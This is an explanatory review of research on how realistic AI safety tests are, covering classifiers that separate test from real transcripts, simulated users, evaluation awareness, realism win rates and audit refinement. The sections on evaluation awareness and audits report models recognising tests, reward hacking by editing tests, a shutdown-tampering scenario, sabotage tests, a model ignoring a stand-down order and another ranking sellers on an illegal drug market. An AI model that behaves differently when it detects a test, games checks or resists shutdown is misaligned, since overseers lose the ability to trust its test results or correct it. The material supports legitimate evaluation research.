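Lv and colleagues also used fixed word patterns to search each benchmark's instructions for eight signals. These include naming an existing folder or project, asking for a particular file, setting a constraint such as a format, and requiring the agent to run a command. RealClawBench instructions contain an average of 6.37 of the eight signals each, compared with 4.73 for Terminal-Bench, 3.85 for SWE-bench and 0.95 for GAIA, a set of questions for general assistants. About 92 percent of RealClawBench instructions set a constraint, compared with 42 percent for SWE-bench.

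Lv and colleagues treat a high score as a sign that tasks are close to real requests. The score is weaker evidence than the category distances, because the paper doesn't report what the original requests scored. The pipeline also rewrote the requests, and turning a message into a standalone task that a program can check tends to add file paths, formats and stopping conditions.

One published task asks for an animated video script about the chain rule in calculus. It specifies where to save the file, the names of seven classes, the width and height in pixels, and the background colour. Some of this detail may come from the original user, but the paper describes real requests as often implicit or underspecified. The rewritten instructions could therefore score higher than the messages people typed, and a classifier might easily tell the two apart. Outsiders can't check this because the raw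 logs are private.

This could matter for a safety test, because an agent with a complete specification rarely has to guess what the user wants.

### The behaviour of simulated users

Mehri and colleagues took the goals for their 24 user simulators from 5,000 coding and 5,000 writing conversations in WildChat, a public collection of chatbot logs. The real and simulated conversations therefore have the same topics, so a category distance between them would be close to zero.

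The language model described each user's behaviour under six headings: requests, responses to the assistant, background information, communication style, and two standard schemes for classifying what a message does, such as informing or agreeing. Mehri and colleagues sorted the embedded descriptions into 500 clusters of similar behaviour. Fifteen people checked a sample of the clusters by looking at two descriptions from one cluster and one from another, then picking the odd one out. They were correct 86.7 percent of the time, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing.

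Let P(c) be the share of real users in cluster c, and Q(c) the share of simulated users. The study reports three divergences:

- Forward KL divergence is the sum over all clusters of P(c) × log(P(c)/Q(c)). It is high when real users often do things that the simulator rarely does.
- Backward KL divergence swaps P and Q, so it is high when the simulator often does things that real users rarely do.
- Jensen–Shannon divergence compares P and Q with their average and covers both kinds of error.

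The published values don't quite fit these definitions. The Jensen–Shannon divergence can't exceed a quarter of the sum of the two KL divergences. For the baseline of two groups of real coding users, both KL divergences are 0.025, so the limit is 0.0125, but the value in the table is 0.028. Some step in the calculation must differ from the description. The ranking of the simulators is probably more reliable than the exact values, since it hardly changed when Mehri and colleagues varied the number of clusters from 50 to 2,000.

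Gemini 3.1 Pro came closest to real users on coding, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.246. It reproduced much of how people work through a problem, such as asking for alternatives, rejecting a proposed solution and pointing out errors. It rarely produced the terse messages and blunt commands that real users often send, so tests that rely on this simulator would seldom show how an agent handles them. It also produced users who greet the assistant, thank it enthusiastically and say goodbye, a pattern hardly ever found in the logs.

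The friendliness may come from training models to be assistants. In a preliminary experiment on writing tasks, a small Qwen model was closer to real users before that training than after it. UserLM-8b, a model trained to imitate users, had the lowest divergence on writing (0.411), but its training data also came from WildChat, so it may have seen some of the test conversations.

Mehri and colleagues also combined simulators by picking one of two at random for each conversation, which can supply behaviours that one simulator lacks but not those missing from both. Mixing Gemini 3.1 Pro with GPT-5.4 lowered the divergence on coding from 0.246 to 0.226. Mixing Gemma 4 31B with Claude Haiku 4.5 gave 0.346, which is worse than the 0.297 for Gemma alone. An equal mixture can never have a higher Jensen–Shannon divergence than the average of its two members, so a mixture is only impressive if it beats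 the better one. Even the best mixture for coding was about eight times as far from real users as real users were from one another.

The logistic regression from the same study sometimes ranked simulators differently from the cluster comparison. On coding, UserLM-8b was the hardest simulator to tell from real users, with a classifier accuracy of 90.9 percent, compared with 96.4 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But its divergence in the cluster comparison was 0.349, much worse than Gemini's. A classifier can exploit a small difference if it is consistent, while the cluster comparison mainly responds to differences in how common whole patterns of behaviour are. Across all the simulators, the two methods agreed fairly well, with rank correlations of at least 0.80.

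Part of the gap may come from how the comparison was set up rather than from the simulators. The real users talked to ChatGPT or GPT-4, while the simulated users talked to a Qwen model, and people behave differently with different assistants. The extracted goals also left out background that the real users had.

### Training a simulator to fool a classifier

A developer can use a source classifier to improve generated material as well as to measure it. Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues (2025), in *DIAL*, did this with logs from Ash, a mental health support chatbot from the company Slingshot AI. They first trained a Llama model on 160,000 real sessions to write the user's side of the conversation. Then they repeated the following steps three times:

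1. Train a classifier to tell real sessions from the current simulator's sessions. It reads the conversation in order and estimates, after each user message, the probability that the session is real.
2. Find the two user messages in a simulated session that lowered this estimate the most.
3. Have the simulator write eight alternatives at each of those points, and score them with the classifier.
4. Train the simulator to prefer alternatives that raise the estimate over ones that lower it.

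Zhu and colleagues trained each classifier on 1,600 sessions and tested it on 400 others. They trained a new classifier for every version of the simulator, which makes the test reasonably fair, because a simulator could have learned to exploit the weaknesses of an earlier classifier.

They also showed people pairs of sessions, one real and one simulated, and asked which was real. The table gives the classifier's result after ten turns as a Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect classification. When the two pools are the same size and the classifier has the same error rate on each, the coefficient equals 2 × accuracy − 1. The last column gives the correlation, across 14 chatbots, between the rates at which each caused problems for simulated users and for real users.

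| Simulator | Classifier after ten turns | Pairs people got right (percent) | Correlation with real problem rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before adversarial training | 0.80 | 67 | 0.53 |
| After one round | 0.58 | 64 | 0.69 |
| After two rounds | 0.51 | 56 | 0.82 |
| After three rounds | 0.34 | 55 | 0.78 |

The classifier's accuracy fell from roughly 90 percent to 67 percent, so three rounds removed much, but not all, of what it could detect. People's accuracy fell from 67 percent to 55 percent, which is indistinguishable from guessing in a sample of 100 pairs. The classifier did considerably better than people on the original simulator, even though people knew that exactly one session in each pair was real, had worked with the simulators before, and learned the right answer after every pair.

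The classifier performed better on longer conversations. For the original simulator, its coefficient was 0.24 after the first turn, 0.65 after the fifth and 0.80 after the tenth. Chakraborty and colleagues' argument about batches of social media posts implies this kind of increase, though messages in one conversation are not independent. A test that compares only opening messages could therefore make a simulator look much more realistic than it is over a whole conversation.

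### A blind test with bank customers

In *Screen Before You Serve*, Alcobaça, Rossell and colleagues (2026) compared human judges with simpler measures at the bank Nubank. They used Snowglobe, a commercial simulator that invents both the customers and the results of the agent's tool calls. The agent answered questions about bank card delivery. They had 1,000 real conversations and 250 simulated ones for each of four versions of the agent.

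Seven people who knew the subject read 50 real and 50 simulated conversations with the latest version, without the tool calls, and labelled each one real or simulated. They were right about 42 of the real ones and 35 of the simulated ones, an accuracy of 77 percent. TV is therefore at least 0.54, or about 0.40 after allowing for the small sample. Their confidence averaged only about 3 out of 5, even when they were right.

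Counting words would have worked about as well as a classifier. Alcobaça and colleagues report the length of the customer's side of the conversation and include a control group of real Nubank conversations on other subjects.

| | Real, card delivery | Simulated, card delivery | Real, other subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median words from the customer | 19 | 111 | 20 |
| 50 words or fewer (percent) | 89.0 | 22.4 | 85.8 |
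| Six or more customer turns (percent) | 24.0 | 55.0 | 17.7 |

A rule that labels a conversation "simulated" if the customer writes more than 50 words would correctly label 89.0 percent of the real conversations and 77.6 percent of the simulated ones, an average of 83.3 percent. These figures cover all four versions of the agent, while the readers saw only one, so the comparison is rough. But it suggests that the readers did not make full use of a simple cue. The simulator also limited conversations to eight customer turns, and about a quarter of the simulated conversations reached that limit.

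Embeddings gave the opposite result. For every version of the agent, the average embedding of the simulated conversations was closer to that of the real card-delivery conversations than the control group's was. The control group was almost identical to the real conversations in length, while the simulated ones were very different. The embeddings mainly reflected the subject of the conversations, while the word counts reflected how customers write. A developer could therefore argue that the simulation was close to real use, or that it was not, by choosing which measure to report.

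The same contrast appears in the other comparisons. Category distances measure differences in what people ask an agent to do, but would give a perfect score to a simulator that pursues real users' goals in an unnatural way. Trained classifiers detect nearly any consistent difference, including a cap on the number of turns, but their scores don't show which differences matter. People can explain why a conversation seems implausible, but they are poor at noticing that a phrase or a length is slightly too common across hundreds of conversations. A person might also find every WebArena task plausible, even though the benchmark's category distance from OpenClaw's sessions is the highest possible.

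### Realism and the accuracy of test results

The studies of Ash and Nubank also checked whether tests with simulated users gave the same results as real use. In the study by Zhu and colleagues, the correlation between simulated and real problem rates rose from 0.53 to a best of 0.82 as the simulator became harder to detect, but 14 chatbots are too few to be confident about this increase. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.83 for the original correlation and from about 0.51 to 0.94 for the best one. The third round also made the simulator harder to detect without improving the correlation.

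An ordinary Llama model with no training on real sessions had a correlation of 0.63, higher than the original trained simulator, but its messages were much less like those of real users. It scored 0.12 on a similarity scale from 0 to 1, while the trained simulator scored 0.94. Untrained models also simulated users who were so agreeable that chatbots ran into far fewer problems than they did with real people. A simulator can apparently rank chatbots fairly well while badly underestimating how often they fail, and safety testers usually need to know both.

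Zhu and colleagues also repeated a live experiment in simulation, using the version of their simulator from before adversarial training. The experiment tested a change that was meant to improve three chatbots but made things worse. They describe the simulated and real results as consistent in direction for all three chatbots, but their figures support this for only two. For the third, the simulated problem rate rose from 1.78 to 2.13 percent, while the real one fell from 1.54 to 1.42 percent, a drop small enough to be due to chance. A language model identified the problems in both settings. In a sample of real sessions, a human annotator agreed with only 45 percent of the problems it flagged.

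Alcobaça and colleagues compared Snowglobe with a simpler simulator, in which one language model played the customer and another invented the tool results. Neither was clearly closer to real conversations by embedding distance. Snowglobe was closer for two versions of the agent, tied for one, and further away for the other. But only Snowglobe correctly identified the best and worst versions, while the simpler simulator ranked the best version last.

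| Failure score (lower is better) | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Version 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 0.408 | 0.437 | 0.363 | 0.297 |
| Snowglobe | 0.331 | 0.556 | 0.338 | 0.303 |
| Simpler simulator | 0.453 | 0.432 | 0.379 | 0.457 |

Four versions are too few to show that Snowglobe is generally reliable, and Snowglobe greatly overestimated the failures of version 2. The result shows that two simulators can be about equally close to real use on one measure and still lead a developer to opposite decisions. It also shows that simulations can be useful even when they are easy to detect. Snowglobe's conversations were distinguishable from real ones, both by people and from word counts, yet using them led to the correct choice of the best version.

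### Agent safety benchmarks

No published study appears to have trained a source classifier to tell the tasks in AgentHarm, ToolEmu or Agent-SafetyBench from naturalistic ones. These are among the best-known tests of agent safety, so the most direct evidence of how far such tasks differ from real ones is missing.

There are reasons to expect a large difference between generated and real tasks. *ANCHOR* (2026), a project that tests agents on harms documented in legal cases, criticises existing benchmarks because people or language models often invented the harmful tasks without basing them on a recorded harm. *ANCHOR* describes Agent-SafetyBench as a mixture of cases adapted from earlier benchmarks and more than 1,000 that a GPT model generated. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) puts the total for Agent-SafetyBench at 2,000 cases. For AgentHarm,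 it lists 104 synthetic tools and 110 basic tasks, which become 440 with variations.

In a simple comparison of AgentHarm with existing logs, all the generated tasks would be harmful and all the real ones harmless. Every AgentHarm task is an explicitly harmful request, and Lv and colleagues screened harmful content out of RealClawBench, so the TV between those two collections is 1 however realistic the AgentHarm tasks are. A classifier could probably also separate them by the names of the synthetic tools alone.

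Even a study that used harmless versions of the AgentHarm tasks would have only about 110 independent items, because variations of the same task belong in the same fold. That is enough to detect a large difference but not a subtle one.

Agent-SafetyBench would also allow an easier experiment that needs no logs. A researcher could train a classifier to tell the GPT-generated cases from the adapted ones, then check whether agents fail at different rates on the two groups after matching them for type of risk. This would show whether the generator left detectable traces and whether they are associated with a change in agents' behaviour. The experiment could not measure how far either group is from real use, because the adapted cases also come from benchmarks.

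### What the logs leave out

Logs are the best available reference for real use, but they record only part of it. All the sessions behind RealClawBench came from employees of the organisation that ran the OpenClaw deployment. People who know their employer may read their requests are presumably less likely to try anything improper. WildChat came from a free chatbot on a site popular with software developers, and Mehri and colleagues used only its English conversations. Nubank's card-delivery logs cover one kind of problem at one bank. A generated scenario could differ greatly from all of these logs and still resemble what a hospital or law firm would ask an agent to do.

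The records from Ash also include only users who agreed to let researchers use their sessions, and people with the most sensitive problems may have been the most likely to refuse. Zhu and colleagues could not have measured this effect properly without reading the sessions of those who refused.

Many sessions can't become test tasks. For example, Lv and colleagues rejected sessions that depended on private services when they could not build a substitute. An agent with access to a live payment system or customer database can do more damage than one that edits a local file, so this filter may remove some of the riskiest tasks. The category distances can't fully measure this effect, because two tasks of the same type can carry very different risks.

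Logs also go out of date. The mix of task types changed fairly little between the original and later OpenClaw sessions, with a Jensen–Shannon divergence of 0.0135 bits, which corresponds to a TV of at most about 0.14. But the product may change faster than its users do. Nubank went through ten versions of its card-delivery agent in 212 days, and some of them added tools that let customers do new things. The WildChat users were reacting to ChatGPT and GPT-4, and people may expect different things from the agents available in late 2026.

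The shortage of harmful cases is the hardest limit to overcome. If one session in 10,000 contained a serious attempt at misuse, the original OpenClaw logs would contain about eight such sessions, too few to train or test a classifier. The screening for harmful content would remove them anyway. Lv and colleagues don't report how many sessions that screening removed, so readers can't estimate the rate from their logs.

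Harmful cases can be common enough to matter even when a sample of logs contains none. If a developer reads 5,000 randomly chosen sessions and finds no harmful ones, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.06 percent at 95 percent confidence. An agent that handled a million sessions a day could then face up to about 600 harmful ones daily, and the developer would have no real examples to compare with the generated ones.

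## Language models judging whether a transcript is a test

The agent never saw the output of the classifiers described so far, so they could not affect the result of a test. But the agent itself may be good at telling generated tasks from real ones. If it recognises a simulated office as a simulation, it may behave differently there than in a real one. Evaluation awareness is a model's recognition that it is in a test, whether or not it says so.

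A model's awareness that it is being tested can distort the results in either direction. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model may behave well because it recognizes a test, or badly because it has worked out that nothing in a simulation has real consequences. In a test of ability, it may underperform on purpose or use its knowledge of the benchmark to cheat.

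It is unclear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues review the evidence in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) and find it mixed. Schoen and colleagues changed how often models took covert actions by adding or deleting thoughts about testing in the models' reasoning. Knecht and colleagues made similar edits to open-weight reasoning models and found at most small effects on their answers. So a developer can't assume that the result of a recognisable test is either right or wrong.

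### Asking the model

The most direct way to measure recognition is to show a model a transcript and ask whether it comes from an evaluation. Needham, Edkins and colleagues made the first systematic measurement of this kind in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025). They tested nine of the leading models of the time on 1,000 transcripts collected from 61 sources. According to Li and colleagues, the best AUC was 0.83 on the whole collection and 0.95 on transcripts of agents using tools. By the earlier conversion, the total variation distance (TV) between tests and real use was at least 0.42 for all transcripts and 0.68 for the agent transcripts.

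*EvalDetectBench* extends this work with newer models and 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. Each judge answers up to five questions about a transcript, and the transcript's score is the share of answers that are "evaluation". The AUCs of the 12 judges ranged from 0.76 for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. In each of the three commercial model families, the newest model did best.

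Some of that success may come from uninteresting differences between the pools. About 76 percent of the test transcripts are chats, compared with 56 percent of the real ones, so a classifier that only checked whether a transcript was a chat would have an AUC of about 0.60. Many of the tests are also short question-and-answer tasks, which a judge could recognise by the same exam formatting that Devbunova's classifier had learned to detect.

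The wording of the question strongly affects the judge's answer. Li and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 about transcripts from two benchmarks of coding and office work. It labelled at most 5 percent of them as tests when asked about the motivation behind them, but more than 89 percent when asked about their origin. Both answers are defensible, because a benchmark can contain bugs that somebody really needed to fix. Different questions also suit different judges, so the set that Needham and colleagues chose for GPT-4.1 lowered other models' AUCs by up to 0.08.

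The model that acted as the agent also affects the score. Li and colleagues took real coding sessions run by six different models and had each of the six judge about 50 sessions from each. Every judge rated Claude Opus 4.5's sessions the least test-like. The identity of the agent accounted for 11.25 percent of the variation in scores, and still accounted for 8 to 11 percent after the judges had rewritten up to nine of the last messages. This is a concern for methods that replace only the last reply, such as OpenAI's deployment simulation. But judges hardly favoured sessions from their own model family, so a tendency for models to rate their own habits as natural is less likely to explain the near-chance results Souly and colleagues got on ordinary tasks.

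Asking a model whether a transcript is a test has two further weaknesses. The question may make the model suspicious, although this leaves the AUC unchanged if it raises the scores of real and test transcripts equally. The model might also answer dishonestly, and Li and colleagues know of no study that has tested for this. They treat the result as an upper limit on what a model would notice without being asked, since a model that can't spot a test when asked is unlikely to do so on its own.

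### Spoken suspicion

Another method is to search the model's reasoning and replies, usually with a second language model, for remarks such as "this looks like a test". This method needs no real transcripts, and it shows what the model considered during the test rather than what it could work out afterwards. But it gives only a lower limit on how often the model recognises tests, because it misses cases the model doesn't mention.

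Asking a model afterwards whether it was being tested and counting how often it raises the possibility unprompted can give opposite results. Donnelly and colleagues cite measurements by the UK AI Security Institute on Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6. When the institute asked afterwards, Opus 4.5 identified 12.5 percent of tests and Opus 4.6 identified 45.5 percent. But the share of tests in which the model spontaneously mentioned being evaluated fell from 11.0 to 2.3 percent. A developer who relied on spontaneous mentions would have concluded that the newer model was less aware of being tested.

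Souly and colleagues found a smaller contrast when they tested whether models would sabotage safety research. Without a separate reasoning step, a preview version of Opus 4.5 mentioned that it might be in a test in 12.7 percent of cases, and Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26.5 percent. When asked directly, the Opus model was slightly better than Sonnet at telling tests from real use.

The count also depends on which part of the record the developer searches. Souly and colleagues used Petri, an auditing tool in which one language model, the auditor, tests another, the agent. The auditor invents a scenario, plays the user and makes up the tool results. If the agent voices suspicion, the auditor can rewind the conversation and try something else. The last version of the conversation may then contain no suspicious remark, even though the agent made one before the rewind.

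### Probes on internal activations

Researchers can use a linear probe to look for a model's recognition that it is being tested in its activations, the internal numbers it computes as it processes text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) built one from 16 pairs of prompts in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. One prompt in each pair states that the model is talking to a real user, and the other that it is talking to an AI evaluator. The average difference between the two sets of activations defines a direction, and a new prompt's score is the position of its activations along that direction.

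The probes were tested on real chats and questions from an honesty benchmark. In all six open-weight models studied, the probe had an AUC above 0.7 at the best layer, though picking the best of many layers may inflate this figure. At least 93.9 percent of each model's answers showed no sign that the model suspected a test. More importantly, the prompts with the most test-like activations were not the ones that led to suspicious remarks. The correlation between the two measures never exceeded 0.19, and in four of the six models a random direction did at least as well as the probe.

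Still, when Heidari and colleagues pushed the activations of Qwen3-8B and two Olmo models towards the "evaluator" side of the direction, the models mentioned testing more often.

Like any other source classifier, a probe can also pick up simple features of the prompt. *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) therefore compares its probes with classifiers that use only prompt length or special tokens, and with random directions.

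A more basic problem with checking a probe against source labels is that the labels record where a prompt came from, while evaluation awareness depends on whether the model thought the prompt was a test. Real users sometimes send a chatbot test-like questions, and a model may treat a benchmark question as an ordinary request.

Donnelly and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning a Qwen model to put a section sign (§) in its answer whenever it judged a prompt to be a test, without mentioning testing in its reasoning. This gave them a label for each prompt. When they told the model that it was not in an evaluation, the sign appeared in fewer than 1 percent of its answers, so the sign seems to track the idea of a test.

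They then tried to predict the sign from the model's activations before it appeared. The best of ten probes had a median AUC of 0.66 across four datasets, and on two of them it was no better than chance. Two other methods of interpreting activations had median AUCs of 0.72 and 0.63. These discouraging results provide little evidence about agents, because the sign appeared in almost every answer to MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, but in none of the AgentHarm tasks. Even when the prompt stated that the model was under evaluation, the sign appeared in only 6.3 percent of those tasks.

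### The realism win rate step by step

Kissane and colleagues wanted a measure that didn't depend on what the model chose to say or on how readily it called something a test. Separate ratings had failed on the second count. When they asked Sonnet 4.5 to rate the realism of single transcripts from 0 to 10, most ratings fell near a few values, and the model confidently labelled some real coding sessions as tests. They settled on comparing pairs:

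1. Run an audit with Petri and keep the transcript. If the auditor rewound the conversation, keep only the last version.
2. Collect real transcripts. Kissane and colleagues used 25 coding sessions by one of the authors. They also made a mixed set of 30: ten coding sessions, ten real chats with harmful requests, and ten real chats with users in unusual or vulnerable situations.
3. Show a judge the audit and one real transcript. Tell it that one of the two is a synthetic evaluation, and ask it to rank them by realism.
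4. Repeat this with every real transcript. The audit's win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge ranks it as the more realistic.
5. Average the win rates of all the audits.

This average is one minus an AUC if the judge scores each transcript independently of the other.

The main experiment used five scenarios about reward hacking, here meaning changing a test to make it pass instead of fixing the program. In each scenario, a user asks the agent to fix a bug and tells it not to modify the tests, but one of the tests requires something impossible. Kissane and colleagues ran ten audits per scenario. In these audits, giving the auditor real prompts, tools and codebases raised the figure mentioned earlier from 4.6 to 32.8 percent.

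The judge's written reasoning gives some idea of why. With the real material, the judge was much less likely to call the audit too clean, and it cited unrealistic users and artificial pressure less often. It cited inconsistent tool results slightly more often, probably because a larger environment was harder for the auditor to track.

The large gain in realism did not significantly change how often Sonnet 4.5 hacked the tests. The artificial details that the auditor had previously invented made the audits very easy to spot, but they may not have affected how often the model hacked. However, with only 50 audits in each condition, a difference of ten percentage points could easily have gone undetected unless hacking was very rare or nearly universal. Kissane and colleagues also point out that a model might change its behaviour only when it is almost certain that a situation is real, and the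 judge still picked out the more realistic audits about two times out of three. When they repeated the experiment with the older Sonnet 3.7, hacking rose slightly, but the uncertainty was large.

In audits of sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear), however, real material barely improved the win rate. Kissane and colleagues gave the auditor examples of real users' messages and showed the judge only the opening message. An auditor can copy a codebase directly, but it has to write a new message itself.

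### Why the judge sees only two transcripts

Kissane and colleagues also tried hiding one audit among many real transcripts and asking the judge to find it. They could make the task harder by adding more real transcripts. They dropped the idea partly because agent transcripts are long, so a set of them was expensive to judge and often exceeded the amount of text the judge could process. The other reason was that the judge could find the audit by looking for the odd one out. In the sycophancy experiment, it cited the audit being much longer than the other conversations, although many real conversations are long and many tests are short.

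A trained source classifier looks for the odd one out, which is a sensible way to find out whether two pools differ. This is less suitable for predicting what an agent will notice, because an agent in the middle of a task has no real transcripts for comparison. Even a single real transcript gives the judge some basis for comparison, so the realism win rate lies somewhere between a measure of separability and a measure of what the agent would recognise by itself.

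### Environment cues and task cues

Souly and colleagues distinguish between two kinds of cue that might lead a model to recognise a test. Environment cues come from flaws in the simulation, such as a user who writes strangely or a tool that returns implausible results. Task cues come from the situation itself, as in their sabotage tests, where the model worked as a research assistant inside an AI company and had opportunities to undermine safety research.

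To reduce the environment cues, the researchers studied the requests that Claude Code sends and copied its tools and the way it manages a conversation. On the sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 judged their version less test-like than the original Petri in 74 percent of comparisons. The models could still tell these scenarios from real use, and they often cited the high stakes in their explanations, which a better simulation does not change.

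Kissane and colleagues found the same limit in a shutdown scenario, where the agent learns that a newer model is about to replace it and can tamper with the shutdown script. Against the mixed set of real transcripts, the win rate was close to zero even with real prompts, tools and codebases. A more detailed and plausible version raised it to 15.0 percent, and adding the real material to that version raised it only to 19.3 percent. On routine programming tasks, the real material consistently improved the win rate.

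Kissane and colleagues had Sonnet 4.5 compare real transcripts with one another, and it ranked the harmful chats as the least realistic and the coding sessions as the most realistic. Gemini 3 Pro had less of this bias. A win rate of 50 percent is therefore the wrong target for a simulated harmful request. Even a perfect simulation would lose most of its comparisons with ordinary coding sessions, at least with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge.

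A better target is the win rate of comparable real material. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) builds audits by continuing real sessions, then compares each audit's win rate with that of the session it started from. A drop suggests that the simulated part made the transcript less realistic. Ten of the 30 real sessions in the comparison set contain misbehaviour, so the judge can't identify an audit by its misbehaviour alone.

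Souly and colleagues argue that task cues would do little harm if they made a model equally suspicious in deployment. Kissane and colleagues provide a rough check. They gave Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5 the opening messages of real harmful chats, and the models voiced suspicion in about 1 percent of their responses. In Souly and colleagues' sabotage scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 did so in 26 to 36 percent of cases. The two rates are not directly comparable, because one-message chats are very different from long research tasks, but the gap is large enough to cast doubt on the idea that a model will be about as suspicious in dangerous real situations as it is in tests.

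### Order effects and separate scores

In a critique of the realism win rate, Menon measured how much it depends on the order of the two transcripts. Menon ran five audits about shutdown and five about tampering with a monitoring system, and compared them with ten real technical conversations. Each scenario had 300 comparisons, half with the audit first. When the audit came second, its win rate was 30 to 43 percentage points higher with Sonnet 4.5 as the judge, and 7 to 9 points higher with Opus 4.5.

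Showing both orders equally often removes the advantage of either position, but the audit's average win rate can still overstate its realism. Suppose a judge picks the second transcript regardless of content in 43 percent of pairs and identifies the audit correctly in the rest. The audit wins 43 percent of the time when it comes second and never when it comes first, so its balanced win rate is 21.5 percent, entirely because of the order effect. The balanced rates for Sonnet 4.5 were 28 to 45 percent, so the order effect could explain a large part of them but probably not all.

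Kissane and colleagues' standard audits had an average win rate of only 4.6 percent, which limits how large the order effect could have been. If both orders were equally common, their win rates differed by at most 9.2 points, because neither rate can be below zero. At 32.8 percent, the difference could have been much larger. The order effect may therefore grow as audits become harder to recognise, so some of the gain from real material could come from the judge tending to guess "second" when in doubt. Such guessing would still be a sign that the judge found the pairs harder to tell apart.

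As with Sonnet 4.5, the pairwise comparisons for Opus 4.5 disagreed with the separate scores. Its balanced win rates were 4.4 to 7 percent, but its separate scores implied a rate of zero, because no audit had a higher average score than any real conversation. Part of the disagreement may arise because Menon averaged three scores, which removes some of the judge's random errors, whereas each pairwise comparison includes them.

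The critique used only ten real conversations, two judges from the same company, and audits generated with a single pair of models. Menon recommends showing every pair in both orders and using the win rate alongside other measures. Both recommendations seem sound even if the size of the order effect differs for other judges.

### Critique refinement and the deployment harness

Ahlqvist and colleagues use the tested model's own judgment to make an audit more realistic while it is running. They call this critique refinement. Before each message or tool result, the auditor and copies of the tested model go through the following steps:

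1. The auditor drafts the message or tool result.
2. A copy of the tested model criticises the draft and suggests how to make the transcript look more like deployment.
3. The auditor rewrites the draft.
4. Another copy compares the two versions and keeps the more deployment-like one.

In the main experiment, the auditor made four drafts at a time and put each through two rounds of criticism. A knockout tournament then selected one of the four results for use in the audit.

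Their second technique, the deployment harness, runs the tested model inside a real coding product, such as Claude Code for Anthropic's models, so the system prompt, tool definitions and automatic reminders are genuine. Software intercepts the model's requests to let the auditor still supply the user's messages and the tool results.

Each tested model judged its own audits against 40 real transcripts. The table gives realism win rates in percent, first for critique refinement on 149 varied scenarios, then for the harness on 24 coding scenarios.

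| Tested model | Standard audit, varied scenarios | With critique refinement | Standard audit, coding scenarios | With harness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 26 | 9 | 21 |
| Opus 4.8 | 2 | 7 | 2 | 3 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1 | 6 | 0.1 | 3 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14 | 23 | 1 | 3 |

A low win rate may only mean that the model is a better judge, so the rows are not a ranking of how realistic the audits were. Among these four models, the harness's gains are statistically significant only for Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.5. Combining the two techniques gave the best result on the coding scenarios for every model, but GPT-5.5's combined rate was only 9 percent.

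Critique refinement also reduced spoken suspicion, while the harness left it roughly unchanged. As a check, one researcher rated 65 transcripts by hand, mostly without knowing which model or technique had produced them, and also found less suspicion after critique refinement.

The same model helps write the audit and judges it, so the gain might appear only when that model is the judge. Ahlqvist and colleagues tested this on the coding scenarios by having GPT-5.5 judge the audits of Opus 4.8 and Opus 4.8 judge those of GPT-5.5. Both techniques still improved the win rate. The researchers also removed the harness's system prompts, tool definitions and reminders from the transcripts before judging. The gains mostly remained, but they disappeared with Gemini 3.5 Flash as the judge, apparently because it had been responding to the harness's text.

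The choice of real transcripts for comparison also had a large effect. In the experiment that started from the first messages of 50 real sessions, Sonnet 4.6's win rate stayed below 20 percent with either technique when the judge compared each simulation with its original session. When the judge compared the simulations with all 50 sessions, the win rate was 31.3 percent even without either technique. A simulation is evidently easier to spot next to a real transcript of the same task. Some of the judgments were also circular: one transcript beat a second, the second beat a third, and the third beat the first. Fixed realism scores could not produce that result, which is another reason to be careful about converting win rates into AUCs.

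### Losing sight of the intended test

The drift from the test's purpose under critique refinement, described earlier, was by far the largest for GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues traced it to the copy of the model acting as critic. On ten of the worst-affected scenarios, the audits returned to their purpose when Opus 4.8 replaced GPT-5.5 as the critic, but not when it replaced GPT-5.5 as the tested model or as the judge of drafts. GPT-5.5 mentioned the scenario's specific aim in about 9 percent of its criticisms, compared with 49 percent for Opus 4.8. The gains in realism persisted in scenarios where the audit stayed close to its purpose, so the drift does not explain them.

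Critique refinement is also expensive. With a similar budget, a developer could let the auditor continue for up to 235 turns instead of 30 and try several versions of the conversation. For Sonnet 4.6, the most realistic of these versions had an average win rate of 18 percent, compared with 28 percent for critique refinement on the same scenarios. But the worst versions from the longer audits showed more misbehaviour. Ahlqvist and colleagues therefore recommend longer audits for finding as much misbehaviour as possible, and critique refinement when the main worry is that a model is adjusting its behaviour for the test.

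### What the more realistic audits brought out

Two other language models scored each audit for concerning behaviour. After critique refinement, the scores rose for Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, and fell for GPT-5.5. If refinement had only made the models less aware of the test, then awareness had presumably been suppressing misbehaviour in the first three models and causing it in GPT-5.5. Ahlqvist and colleagues' reading of the transcripts suggests a simpler explanation, which is that the audits had become less direct and the models responded differently to that.

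In one scenario, the agent is a shopping assistant on an illegal drug market. The standard audit makes this explicit, and all the models refuse to help. After critique refinement, the instructions look like those for ordinary shop software, and the customer, who has had a bad experience with a scammer, asks for sellers with good reviews. Sonnet 4.6 searches the listings and returns a ranked table of sellers before changing course in its next reply. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 still refuse.

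Much of GPT-5.5's concerning behaviour in the standard audits was drastic action under pressure. As the monitoring system of a power station, it found evidence of falsified emissions figures, ignored an order to stand down and sent the regulator a second alert. In the refined audit, nobody ordered it to stand down and no false report was about to go out. GPT-5.5 sent one alert through the authorised channel and left further action to the managers.

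These findings about the models are useful because real misuse may well look more like the second drug-market conversation than the first. But they don't show that the models behaved differently because they no longer recognised the test. The task changed along with the realism, and Sonnet 4.6 might have searched for the sellers even if it had been sure the market was fictional.

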